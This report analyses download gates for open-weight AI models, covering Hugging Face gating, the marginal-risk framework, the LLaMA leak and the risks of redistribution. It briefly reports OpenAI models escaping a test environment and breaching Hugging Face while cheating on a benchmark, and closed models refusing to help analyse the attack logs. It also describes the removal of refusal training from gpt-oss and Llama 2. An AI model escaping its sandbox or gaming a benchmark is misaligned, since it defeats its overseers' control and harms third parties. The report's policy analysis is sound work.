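# Open-source advocates and academics on download gates for open-weight AI models

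## What a download gate is, and the 2023 call for openness

A download gate is a condition a person must meet before a host releases an AI model's weights to them. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Some developers let anyone download their weights from a public website. Others require people to accept terms, give contact details, wait for approval or connect from a permitted country. Open-source advocates and academics disagree about whether gates keep models away from people who would misuse them, and about whether gates treat applicants fairly. But most of the public argument is about whether developers should release weights at all, and readers mostly have to infer how it applies to gates.

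### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights and lets others use it only through its own service or selected hosts. It is open-weight if the public can download the weights, with or without conditions. (Most open-weight models are not open source in the strict sense, because the developer withholds the training data and code.) The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access, from models that no user can use to models released with weights, data and code and no restrictions. It puts Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 on the same open-weight level, although Meta makes people apply for Llama and DeepSeek lets anyone download R1.

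A developer who hosts a closed model can monitor its use, limit how fast people send requests, cut off an abuser, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to capability, points out that the developer loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy. Whoever has the copy can retrain it for another purpose, remove its refusals, compress it to run on cheaper hardware and pass the result on, all without the developer's knowledge. Hosting sites can still take a model down. Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual wrongdoers, but a motivated person can look for a copy someone else has posted, or keep their own.

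So a gate can influence only who receives the weights. Once someone has downloaded a copy, the developer has little more control over it than if there had been no gate. The developer may have the recipient's name, along with whatever protection the license provides. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, gives a pessimistic assessment of that protection, citing allegations that people used Meta's models for military purposes that Meta's terms expressly forbid.

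### A gated download, step by step

The Model Hub, run by the company Hugging Face, is the main place to find open-weight models and hosts more than two million of them. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models* documentation, gating is off by default, but a developer can turn on "access requests" in a model's settings. Visitors must then send a request before they can reach the files.

The visitor logs in to a Hugging Face account and applies through a web browser. Applying sends the developer the visitor's username and email address. Developers can also ask visitors to enter a line of text or a date, select a country from a menu, choose a purpose, or tick a box. Hugging Face's sample form asks for the visitor's company, country and intended use (research, education or other), and for a promise to use the model only for non-commercial purposes.

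Under automatic approval, the default setting, the applicant gets the files at once. Under manual approval, the request stays on a pending list until the developer accepts or rejects it, and a rejected applicant cannot ask again. Meta uses manual approval. According to Meta's *Hugging Face* page, the download guide for its Llama models, applicants fill in their details, accept the license and wait for a review that can take up to a few days.

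Approval goes to individuals, not to whole organizations, so ten colleagues must make ten requests. However, one approval can cover many models. Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections* page describes how a paying organization can bundle its models so that approving a person once gives them access to all of the models, "including future ones".

The developer can download a list of every applicant's name, username, email address, status and time of request, and can cancel anyone's access without notice. Canceling stops further downloads from that page but doesn't affect files the person already has. Hugging Face says the feature gives developers "more control over how models are used", but the procedure only controls who downloads them. The common use it mentions is modest: sharing early research models before a wider release.

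Gated models still account for a small share of downloads. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied the Hub's download logs and had annotators examine 2,875 of the most popular models, which account for about half of all downloads. In 2025, gated models made up about 3.6% of downloads in that sample: 2.4% for models that required users to accept conditions, and 1.2% for models that also required them to share information. Both figures were 0.0% in 2022 and earlier. These figures do not show how many of the gates involved a person reading applications.

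### What each kind of gate can establish

The table ranks gates by how hard it is for an honest applicant to get through.

| Gate | What the applicant does | What the developer learns | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through | Logs in, accepts terms, shares contact details | Someone with this account and email address accepted the terms at this time | Whether the name, employer and purpose are true |
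| Manual approval | The same, then waits for a decision | The answers satisfied a reviewer | The same, unless the reviewer checks the answers against something else |
| Identity verification | Shows a document or an institutional post | Who the applicant is, and perhaps for whom they work | What they intend, and how well they will guard their copy |
| Regional block | Connects from a permitted place | Where the connection appears to come from | Everything about the person |

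Hugging Face's standard form includes no identity check. A developer can run one elsewhere and send the decisions back to the Hub by script. Meta used an outside form of this sort for the initial release of Llama 2, requiring people to request access on its own website. *Beyond the Binary* would reserve identity checks for a narrow class of models that exceed defined safety thresholds but offer clear scientific benefit. Only "credentialed researchers" could download them. A credential is decent evidence of who someone is, but weaker evidence of what they will do and almost no evidence of whether a colleague will copy the file.

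Regional blocks come last in the ranking because no answer or credential gets a person past one, but they are the weakest of the four as a test of the person. Hugging Face lets developers block users in the European Union, but only on a model that already has a gate. The block relies on IP address, the network address of the connection, so it can wrongly exclude or admit travelers and people using virtual private networks. Hugging Face suggests it for models whose licenses forbid distribution in the EU, so its purpose is legal compliance, and there is little reason to expect it to reduce misuse.

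### The Mozilla statement

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* is the best-known collective defense of open models. Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, published it in the week of 30 October 2023. That week, President Biden issued an executive order on AI, and the British government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The following week, two signatories complained in a Mozilla post, *A Third Way on AI* (2023), that some people were using fear of human extinction to propose measures that would shut down open-source AI. They wanted work on "responsible release" instead.

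The statement is short. Its signatories concede that malicious actors can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly. They reply that the same is true of proprietary technology, and that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". They call it naive at best to think that tight proprietary control is the only protection against harm on the scale of a society. They also warn that hasty regulation of the wrong kind can concentrate power and hurt competition. Then they ask for investment in a range of approaches, from open source to open science, with three aims:

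- to speed up understanding of what AI can do and what harm it can cause, through independent research and shared knowledge;
- to increase public scrutiny and accountability, by helping regulators adopt tools for monitoring large AI systems;
- to lower the barriers for newcomers who want to build AI responsibly.

The stored page shows 1,821 signatures. Signatories near the top include the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, the security expert Bruce Schneier, Stella Biderman of the open research group EleutherAI, Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral, government ministers from France and Taiwan, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who later co-wrote the 2024 paper on marginal risk.

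The statement doesn't mention gating, and it wouldn't be safe to infer a position on gates from it, because the signatories say they hold "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released". Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024) describes the range of opinion in the field, from people who favor staged release, in which a model goes to progressively wider groups, to people who want every part of an AI system to be as open as possible. Two of the signatories, Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau, worked at Meta, which was already requiring people to apply for access to Llama 2. Julien Chaumond of Hugging Face, the company that supplies the gates, also signed.

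### Does wide scrutiny make models safer?

The statement's argument depends mostly on its claim about scrutiny, but it gives no example, only the assurance that people have seen it "time and time again". The claim is based on open-source software, where outsiders can read the code, find a flaw and submit a fix. Mozilla did cite a case in which critical bugs in AI development tools were caught through open source, but those bugs were in ordinary software, which differs from model weights in a way that matters to the claim.

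The argument that openness helps people find and fix flaws applies well to finding them in open-weight models, but poorly to fixing them. Outsiders with the weights can run tests that a closed service would not allow, and Bengio and colleagues agree that having more examiners makes it more likely that someone will identify a harmful flaw, "though this is not guaranteed". A developer can fix a closed model for every user at once, but cannot make users of an open-weight model adopt a better version. People with bad intentions can also examine the weights, and Bengio and colleagues note that they may learn from an open model how to attack similar closed ones. The case for scrutiny is therefore strongest for research that improves the next model, and rather weak for fixing flaws in copies that people already have.

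The signatories did not address download gates, so any implication for them is inference. If safety comes from the number and variety of people examining a model, every applicant a gate deters is a small loss. A click-through gate would do little harm by that measure, and manual approval would do more, particularly if reviewers favor well-known institutions. But if a few hundred specialists find most of the flaws that matter, a gate that admits them quickly could keep most of the benefit. The statement offers no basis for choosing between these assumptions. A gate could be acceptable to a supporter of staged release as one of the stages, but not to someone who wants everything open.

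### The 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

In March, Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil-liberties group, publicized a joint letter asking the White House and Congress to exercise "great caution" over whether and how to regulate the publication of open models. Two years later, Mozilla joined a much more commercial coalition. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, initially listed 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and Mozilla. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) page, which hosts the same letter, listed more than 270 by 3 August, including OpenAI and Google.

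The occasion was a debate inside the Trump administration over Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observed that a company's business model helps predict its position: Nvidia sells chips, and every additional model creates demand for them, while Anthropic sells access to closed models and did not sign. These commercial interests are a reason to examine both sides' arguments with some care, but they don't refute either.

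Much of the letter concerns competition and American leadership. On safety, Nvidia and the other signatories repeat the case for scrutiny and add that defenders against cyberattacks need models comparable to the attackers'. They are franker than the 2023 signatories about the drawbacks, conceding that weights, once released, are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They reject prohibition and ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", but they do not mention gates either.

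An incident from the same month gives some support to the point about defenders. Axios reported that OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so its staff used open models that they could run themselves. This is good evidence for having weights on one's own machines, but not against gates as such, since a defender can apply for access before an emergency. A review lasting several days would still be a problem for a defender who had not applied in advance.

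In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, explained why Mozilla had signed. He argues that a lab can revoke access only for its own customers, and that the people everyone fears "were never customers". The same could be said of a download gate, which screens only people who request access through it. The argument goes too far if a closed model is much more capable than anything available for download, because then non-customers lack the capability too. It depends on what is already available, which is the question of marginal risk.

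Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the letter on 27 July (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). In the reply, which Anthropic published, he writes that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argues that banning US businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. But he thinks open weights may carry a higher risk than closed models, since guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply and nobody can withdraw the weights. He therefore wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to undergo mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, with an exemption for less capable ones. He says the testing would have to be global and include China to be effective.

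Amodei mainly disputes the letter's assumptions that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponize a pandemic virus quickly, while defense would take years even in the best case. Amodei would settle such questions by testing, which seems only partly possible. Tests can measure what a model can do, but whether defenders or attackers gain more also depends on vaccines, patching and how many defenders and attackers there are.

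Amodei does not discuss gates, so their place in this scheme is again inference. A model that testing showed to be harmless would not need one. For a model that could help someone start a pandemic, a gate would seem too weak, because a single approved applicant could repost the weights, as someone did with Meta's LLaMA in 2023. Checking identities before download might be worth the trouble for models between these extremes, which have some dangerous uses and a large research value. Such a gate would at least be better targeted than the ban Amodei rejects, which would bind only legitimate users, because it would try to let those users through and stop the others.

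## The marginal-risk argument and what it implies for gates

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already pose. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of it. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others adapt to their own tasks.) Its 25 authors include academics at Princeton and Stanford and employees of Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla's AI company. At least three of them, Narayanan, Biderman and Pineau, had signed the Mozilla statement. Some therefore had a stake in open release, but their main complaint was about method. Researchers often warned that open models could help with scams, hacking or bioweapons without asking how much the models added to what a search engine or closed model already offered.

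### Six steps and two worked cases

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their framework from threat modeling, a method in computer security. An analyst works through six steps for each kind of misuse. The table lists the steps alongside the two cases Kapoor and colleagues analyzed.

| Step | Question | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images altered without consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, with what resources? | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups make images of acquaintances or public figures |
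| 2. Existing risk | How bad is the problem without open models? | Attackers already have automated tools, some of them free | Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
| 3. Existing defenses | What already limits the harm? | Layered security, rewards for reporting bugs, defenders' own scans | Takedowns by the platforms where images spread |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | What do open models add? | No known case of attackers succeeding with one | Models tuned to depict a particular person, which non-experts can use; documented incidents |
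| 5. Ease of defense | Can new defenses absorb the addition? | Yes, because defenders can use the same models | Hardly, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What would change the answer? | Defenders losing their lead in tools, or failing to use them | Little, because the models already released will stay in circulation |

They concluded that marginal risk was low for finding software flaws and considerable for sexual images of real people. They gave code containing a recently reported flaw to ChatGPT, a closed model, and Llama 2, an open one, and both spotted the problem. A closed model's developer can watch for attackers, but an attacker's request to find a bug looks much like one from the programmer who has to fix it. The difference between open and closed models is much larger for the images, because a closed model's developer can enforce a ban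 on them, while users of an open model can easily get around one.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their low rating for software flaws depends on defenders keeping their better access to the best tools and on stronger models not dramatically changing the balance between attackers and defenders. The rating could therefore go out of date as models improve.

### Seven studies, six of them incomplete

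Kapoor and colleagues also scored seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse, on whether the researchers had addressed each step clearly, partly or not at all. Only Thiel and colleagues' 2023 study of child sexual abuse material addressed every step clearly. They estimated that photorealistic computer-generated material made up less than 1% of the material on the relevant forums, presented evidence that most of this generated material came from Stable Diffusion, an open image model, and examined the weaknesses of possible defenses.

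The other six fell short in different ways. Gopal and colleagues warned in 2023 that open models could help untrained people obtain pandemic viruses, but they did not compare this with what the same people could find online or examine what someone could get by tricking a closed model. Musser showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but Kapoor and colleagues think that distributing propaganda probably costs far more than writing it. They found no evidence of marginal risk in four of the seven studies (on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons).

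Kapoor and colleagues assessed only one study per topic, which is a thin sample. They also marked down some studies for not comparing open models with closed ones, even though those studies had not set out to do so. They note that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed, but it cannot show on its own that open models add risk. Their finding describes the literature as of early 2024 and doesn't establish that the models were safe.

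### From open release to gates

Some of what Kapoor and colleagues wrote applies to gates, although they did not set out to assess them. Under their definition, a model can be open even if the developer restricts who may have it, for instance by age, so long as the weights are widely available. So a model behind a click-through gate would normally count as open. They don't expect such restrictions to offer much protection, calling them "difficult to enforce or verify". They cite the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA and conclude that restricted weights may in effect be available to the public.

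Their discussion of baselines is more useful for judging a gate. Analysts usually measure marginal risk against the world as it is, but Kapoor and colleagues say they can also compare open release with a more restricted release. The analyst then has to examine how well the restrictions work. Their example is a closed model that customers use through the developer's service, but the same comparison works for a gate. The safety value of a gate is the risk of releasing the weights without it, minus the risk of releasing the same weights with it.

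A simple formula, which is not in their paper, separates the parts of that difference:

Harm prevented = H × S × (1 − L) × (1 − A)

- H is the harm that people would do with the ungated model.
- S is the share of that harm that would come from people whom the gate rejects or puts off.
- L is the share of those people who get a leaked copy anyway.
- A is the share of their harm that the rest could still do with an alternative, such as a comparable model that has no gate.

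Suppose, for illustration, that a gate stops half of would-be misusers, that 80% of those stopped find a leaked copy, and that the other 20% can do half as much damage with another model. The gate then prevents 5% of the harm. Perfect screening of applicants would raise this to 10%, while halving the share who find a leaked copy would raise it to 15%. With these numbers, a developer would do better to pursue leaked copies than to screen applicants more carefully. Preventing 5% of the harm may still be worthwhile if the harm is very large.

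### Applying the test to an image model

The following example extrapolates from Kapoor and colleagues' findings about intimate images to a case they did not analyze. Suppose a developer is about to release a new image model and is considering a manual-approval gate.

Most of the people of concern have little technical skill. Having to give a name and invent a purpose would probably put off many of them, so S might be fairly high. But they can use a version that someone more skilled has tuned and posted, so they don't need the original weights. A single approved applicant could supply everyone else, so L would be close to 1. A would also be high, unless the new model were much better at this task than the image models already in circulation. The gate would therefore prevent little of the harm, even though the harm is serious and much of it is done with open models.

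Kapoor and colleagues' advice is consistent with this. They think it is generally not feasible to stop these models from spreading, but they call crackdowns on the distribution of models tailored to make such images "feasible and warranted". That is a job for the sites that host models, and it doesn't require screening everyone who wants the original model.

The result could differ for a specialized biological model with a few hundred legitimate users and no ungated rival. A would be low, and L might also be low if the recipients were laboratories with good security. Identity verification could then prevent a good part of the added risk.

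### What the framework leaves out

Kapoor and colleagues admit that their framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it offers no way to weigh the benefits of openness against the marginal risk. The test for a gate has the same gap. A small reduction in risk might justify a ten-second form, but not a review that holds up thousands of researchers.

They also admit that the framework covers only known kinds of misuse, not "unknown unknowns", and they set aside AI takeover scenarios as speculative. Someone who worries mainly about takeover will learn little from a low rating for software flaws. Gates wouldn't do much to address that worry either, because they screen applicants for bad intentions, and a well-meaning applicant could also lose control of a model.

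### How the US government used the idea

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, built its advice to the president on marginal risk. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had called for a report on open-weight models, and most of those who commented on the approach during the public consultation agreed with it. By the definition in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a risk is marginal only if it meets three conditions:

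- it is greater for models with widely available weights than for closed ones;
- it is greater for large foundation models than for other technology, including search engines and smaller AI models;
- it comes from future releases, over and above the weights already in circulation.

The second condition left the harm with perhaps the best evidence of marginal risk largely outside the definition. Biden's order concerned models with at least tens of billions of weights, but NTIA observed that people make abusive sexual images with much smaller ones.

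NTIA concluded in July 2024 that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed them. One form of access NTIA described, giving weights to "vetted researchers, but not to the general public", is a strict download gate. It also suggested that the government could require hosting platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites. It thought such restrictions should require "significant evidence of risk", but it did not object to developers gating models by choice.

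President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but his administration's AI Action Plan of that July encouraged open-weight models. Federal policy therefore stayed in line with the advice against restrictions that Biden's order had produced, at least until the argument over Chinese models in 2026.

### Missing evidence and a rising baseline

One objection to the marginal-risk argument is that a lack of evidence of harm doesn't show that a model is safe. Kapoor and colleagues would agree, since they call the research insufficient and ask for more. But they also recommend that governments consider further intervention only once research has shown significant marginal risks, so in practice uncertainty favors release. This is a serious weakness because nobody can recall weights after their release. NTIA acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arrive only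 after developers had released the models. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which waiting is risky but governments that act too early can entrench measures that don't work.

Gates have an advantage that the 2024 paper does not discuss. A developer can lift a gate after six months if nothing has gone wrong, but adding one after an ungated release achieves almost nothing. This is a reason to start with a gate when a model's risks are unclear, provided the gate holds long enough for the developer to learn something about them.

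The other objection is that the baseline rises with every release if analysts compare each new model with the open models already released. Ten releases that each add 5% to the risk raise it by 63% in total. Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases compound. NTIA's third condition makes this problem worse, although NTIA added that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another.

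Comparing a model with those already available is the right way to predict what restricting that one model would achieve, but it is a poor rule for a whole industry because every developer can justify a release by pointing to the others' models. Similarly, a single developer's gate may be nearly useless if rivals offer similar models without one, yet a gate that all of them adopted might prevent a good deal of harm. The obvious remedy is to set a limit on absolute risk as well.

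### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019, in August 2025, OpenAI did some of the research that Kapoor and colleagues had asked for. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b. They assumed the attacker could not build such a model from scratch but could spend millions of dollars retraining it.

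They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its abilities. For biology, they then trained it on specialist data and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 competition-style hacking puzzles. They compared the results with three open models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

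On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On four outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It scored below o3 on every cybersecurity test, and none of the models could break into a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small, but accepted that the release might slightly increase what open models could do in biology. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers agreed that the retrained model did not reach "High" in either field.

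OpenAI was judging its own product, but its tests improved on earlier practice, in which developers mostly reported how often the unmodified model refused. Some of the choices made gpt-oss look riskier. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably understated what attackers could already do with those. Other choices could have hidden risk, because most of the biology questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks and the training data was fairly small. The closed baseline also favored open release. It was a version of o3 without refusals for biology, meant to represent the most an attacker could get by tricking the real one. Kapoor and colleagues had warned against assuming that closed safeguards work, but this comparison comes close to assuming that they always fail.

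The tests compared models rather than release methods, so they provide only indirect evidence about gates. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. In the formula, A was high, and a gate on gpt-oss would probably have prevented little. Wallace and colleagues also warned that a series of releases, each a small step, could bring open models to "High" or beyond, and recommended that developers also consider absolute risk.

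### What has changed since 2024

The 2024 findings on biology are now dated. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models were not significantly better than the internet for finding the information needed for a biological attack. NTIA wrote in July 2024 that no current model offered such an advantage. A year later, Wallace and colleagues reported that OpenAI was treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This is weaker evidence than a demonstration of harm, but it makes the difference between open and closed models more important, because attackers can strip such safeguards from weights they have downloaded.

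Bengio and colleagues also estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones. The estimate comes from general benchmarks, but if the same lag applied to biology, open models would have matched ChatGPT Agent by about the middle of 2026. A gate could do the most good on the first open model to reach a dangerous level, because the potential harm is large and no comparable ungated model exists. It would become less useful as ungated models caught up.

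The low rating for software flaws also needs another look. Bengio and colleagues describe growing evidence, from AI companies' own security analyses, that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real attacks. Companies can monitor their own services much more easily than downloaded copies, so this evidence probably covers closed models better than open ones. Defenders have also benefited. Google's Big Sleep agent, which looks for unknown flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. The evidence doesn't show whether attackers or defenders have gained more, or how much of the attackers' gain comes from open weights. The poor cybersecurity scores of gpt-oss now offer little reassurance, since developers have released newer open models, including Kimi K3.

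### The authors' position in 2026

Three of the 2024 authors have since made a case that depends less on marginal risk being low. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization called STABL and explained the views behind it. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defenses beyond aligning the models and limiting their spread. They say the most neglected of these defenses is resilience, which they define as society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

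A download gate limits spread only mildly, so on this view it could be at most a small part of the answer. That seems right for models that already have ungated rivals. It is less clear for a model with a new and dangerous capability, because resilience measures are also unproven. Bengio and colleagues list several, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, but find little concrete evidence about how well most of them work against AI-related harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan themselves accept that slowing change can "buy valuable time", and a gate that kept weights from most misusers for even a few months could give defenders some of that time.

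## Whether gates keep weights from people who would misuse them

A gate gives defenders time only while it works, and critics doubt that many gates work for long. Their view can be summarized as "security theater", meaning a measure that looks protective but does little, though none of them is being quoted here.

Critics of gates point out that files are easy to copy. Someone planning a scam or an attack needs only one copy of the weights and can get it from anyone who has one. To prevent this, the developer has to judge every applicant correctly, then trust everyone it approves to keep the weights private for as long as the model is worth having. The application process delays honest applicants, but dishonest ones can lie or get the weights elsewhere. A gate could even do harm if the developer relied on it and skipped tests it would have run before an open release.

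In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face calls gated downloads "unreliable as a technical mechanism", because researchers share things within their own circles and the developer cannot fully monitor whether an approved user is sharing a screen, a password or the weights themselves. But Solaiman says gates are still a barrier to sharing.

### The LLaMA leak of 2023

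The critics' main evidence is the first version of Meta's LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, which Meta announced on 24 February 2023. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), it would grant access case by case to academic researchers, others affiliated with organizations in academia, government and civil society, and industry research laboratories. The license allowed only noncommercial use. Meta said it imposed these limits "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

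Little is public about how Meta judged the applications. The Decoder noted that many Reddit commenters said Meta had given access without much questioning, which is weak evidence but fits what happened next. The New York Times (2023) reported that Meta released the model to 4,000 researchers outside the company. By the time Meta announced Llama 2, it had received more than 100,000 requests for the original.

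The gate lasted a week. On Friday 3 March, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and it spread quickly, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which users send one another pieces of a file, so there is no central server to shut down. Someone then proposed adding the link to LLaMA's own page on the code-sharing site GitHub, as a joke about the application process, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*. Matthew Di Ferrante, a researcher, told The Verge that he had compared the leaked files with the official ones and that they matched. Meta would not tell The Verge where the leak came from. Al-Sibai inferred in *Facebook’s Powerful ChatGPT Competitor Leaks on 4Chan* that the source was most likely someone with approved access.

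Meta did not deny the leak. In the Vice article *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a Meta spokesperson said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that the release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. Meta also appeared to be sending takedown requests. In one, it told GitHub that a user's copy infringed its copyright, and the copy went offline. Takedown requests work on websites whose operators comply, but they do little to stop people from sharing the weights over BitTorrent.

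Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, made a criticism similar to the security-theater charge. Meserole told CyberScoop that Meta had tried to strike a better balance but ended up "in the worst place of all", with a model still relatively closed to the general public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out".

Three months later, in a US Senate letter (2023) dated 6 June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the leak had happened "regrettably, but predictably". They accepted that open access can help outsiders find and fix flaws, but complained that Meta should have known the model would spread and seemed to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk. They pointed out that LLaMA would write a message from someone posing as a son who needs money, which ChatGPT refused to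 do. In a press release from Senator Josh Hawley's office (2023), they said Meta's vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal".

The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, what it had done to stop the model from spreading, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own systems instead. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach". Experts told VentureBeat that the letter was a threat to open-source AI.

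So the gate failed completely, but it is much less clear that this did any harm. Days after the leak, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan told The Verge that there seemed to be no documented cases of malicious use of such models, apart from things like students cheating. In June, the senators gave examples of how people had used LLaMA: to create dating profiles and automate conversations on Tinder, and to build Alpaca, a Stanford chatbot that its makers withdrew partly because it gave wrong answers. As for crime, they wrote only that it was "easy to imagine" spammers and cybercriminals adopting LLaMA. The case is good evidence that a loose gate on a popular model will leak, but it gives little evidence of how much misuse a tighter gate would have prevented.

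### False applications

Checking an application takes staff and outside records, and can be hard even for a large company. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Because the models were closed, Anthropic could at least withdraw them while it decided what to do.

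A long delay at the gate leaves more time to check applicants, and an applicant's research laboratory is easier to confirm than their nationality. But most gates are much less strict than this.

### Redistribution and the number of recipients

Even with perfect screening, an approved user might pass the weights on, and that risk grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each of n recipients leaks the weights with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that nobody leaks them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses two invented values of p, and its row for 4,000 recipients matches the number of researchers The New York Times reported for LLaMA.

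| Recipients | Chance of no leak if p is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of no leak if p is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 4,000 | 1.8% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 37% |

Cutting the number of recipients to a tenth does about as much good as making each recipient ten times as trustworthy. Cutting the number is probably easier for most developers, but it defeats most of the purpose of an open release.

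The risks of a leak from each recipient are not fully independent, because recipients have things in common, above all the model itself. Depending on the model, many of them may be tempted to share it, or hardly any. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody will leak and an even chance that each recipient will leak with probability 1 in 500. The average risk per recipient is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance of no leak among 10,000 recipients rises from 0.005% to about 50%. Recipients may also share storage, and thirty colleagues who keep the weights on one well-run server are closer to one risk than to thirty.

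A single fixed value of p is also too simple. Someone who means to leak a famous model has a reason to apply for it, so applicants may be more likely to leak it than researchers in general. The risk builds up over time, and a recipient who is careful for a month may be careless after two years. None of this makes a leak unlikely when thousands of people receive a model that many outsiders want.

A leaker can also pass on a more dangerous version of the model. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Chai Toh and Vasu Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from the largest chat version of Llama 2, another gated model, for less than $200 of computing. One approved person with modest skills could do this and share the modified model, and the recipients wouldn't have to repeat the work.

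Much redistribution also happens routinely and in the open. Groups that compress models or convert them to other formats and post the results accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads in the data Longpre and colleagues studied. A converted version of Meta's small Llama 3.2 model was among the ten most downloaded models created in the year to August 2025. If such a version has no gate of its own, people can download it without filling in Meta's form.

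### Comparable models without a gate

Screening is less useful when comparable models have no gate, and a new one can appear suddenly. The Chinese developer Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. If a release like that matches the gated models and anyone can download it, the gates on those models immediately lose most of their value against misuse, however well they screen people.

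How well one model substitutes for another depends on the misuse, though. *Beyond the Binary* contrasts Claude Opus 4, a closed model that Anthropic flagged as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, which scored higher on general benchmarks in July 2025. The paper concedes that those benchmarks don't match Anthropic's own risk measures, which are undisclosed. A model that is an excellent substitute for someone writing scam emails may be a poor one for someone planning work with viruses. Someone defending a gate on a biological model would therefore need to apply the marginal-risk test by comparing that model with its rivals on biology.

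### What friction, records and delay can do

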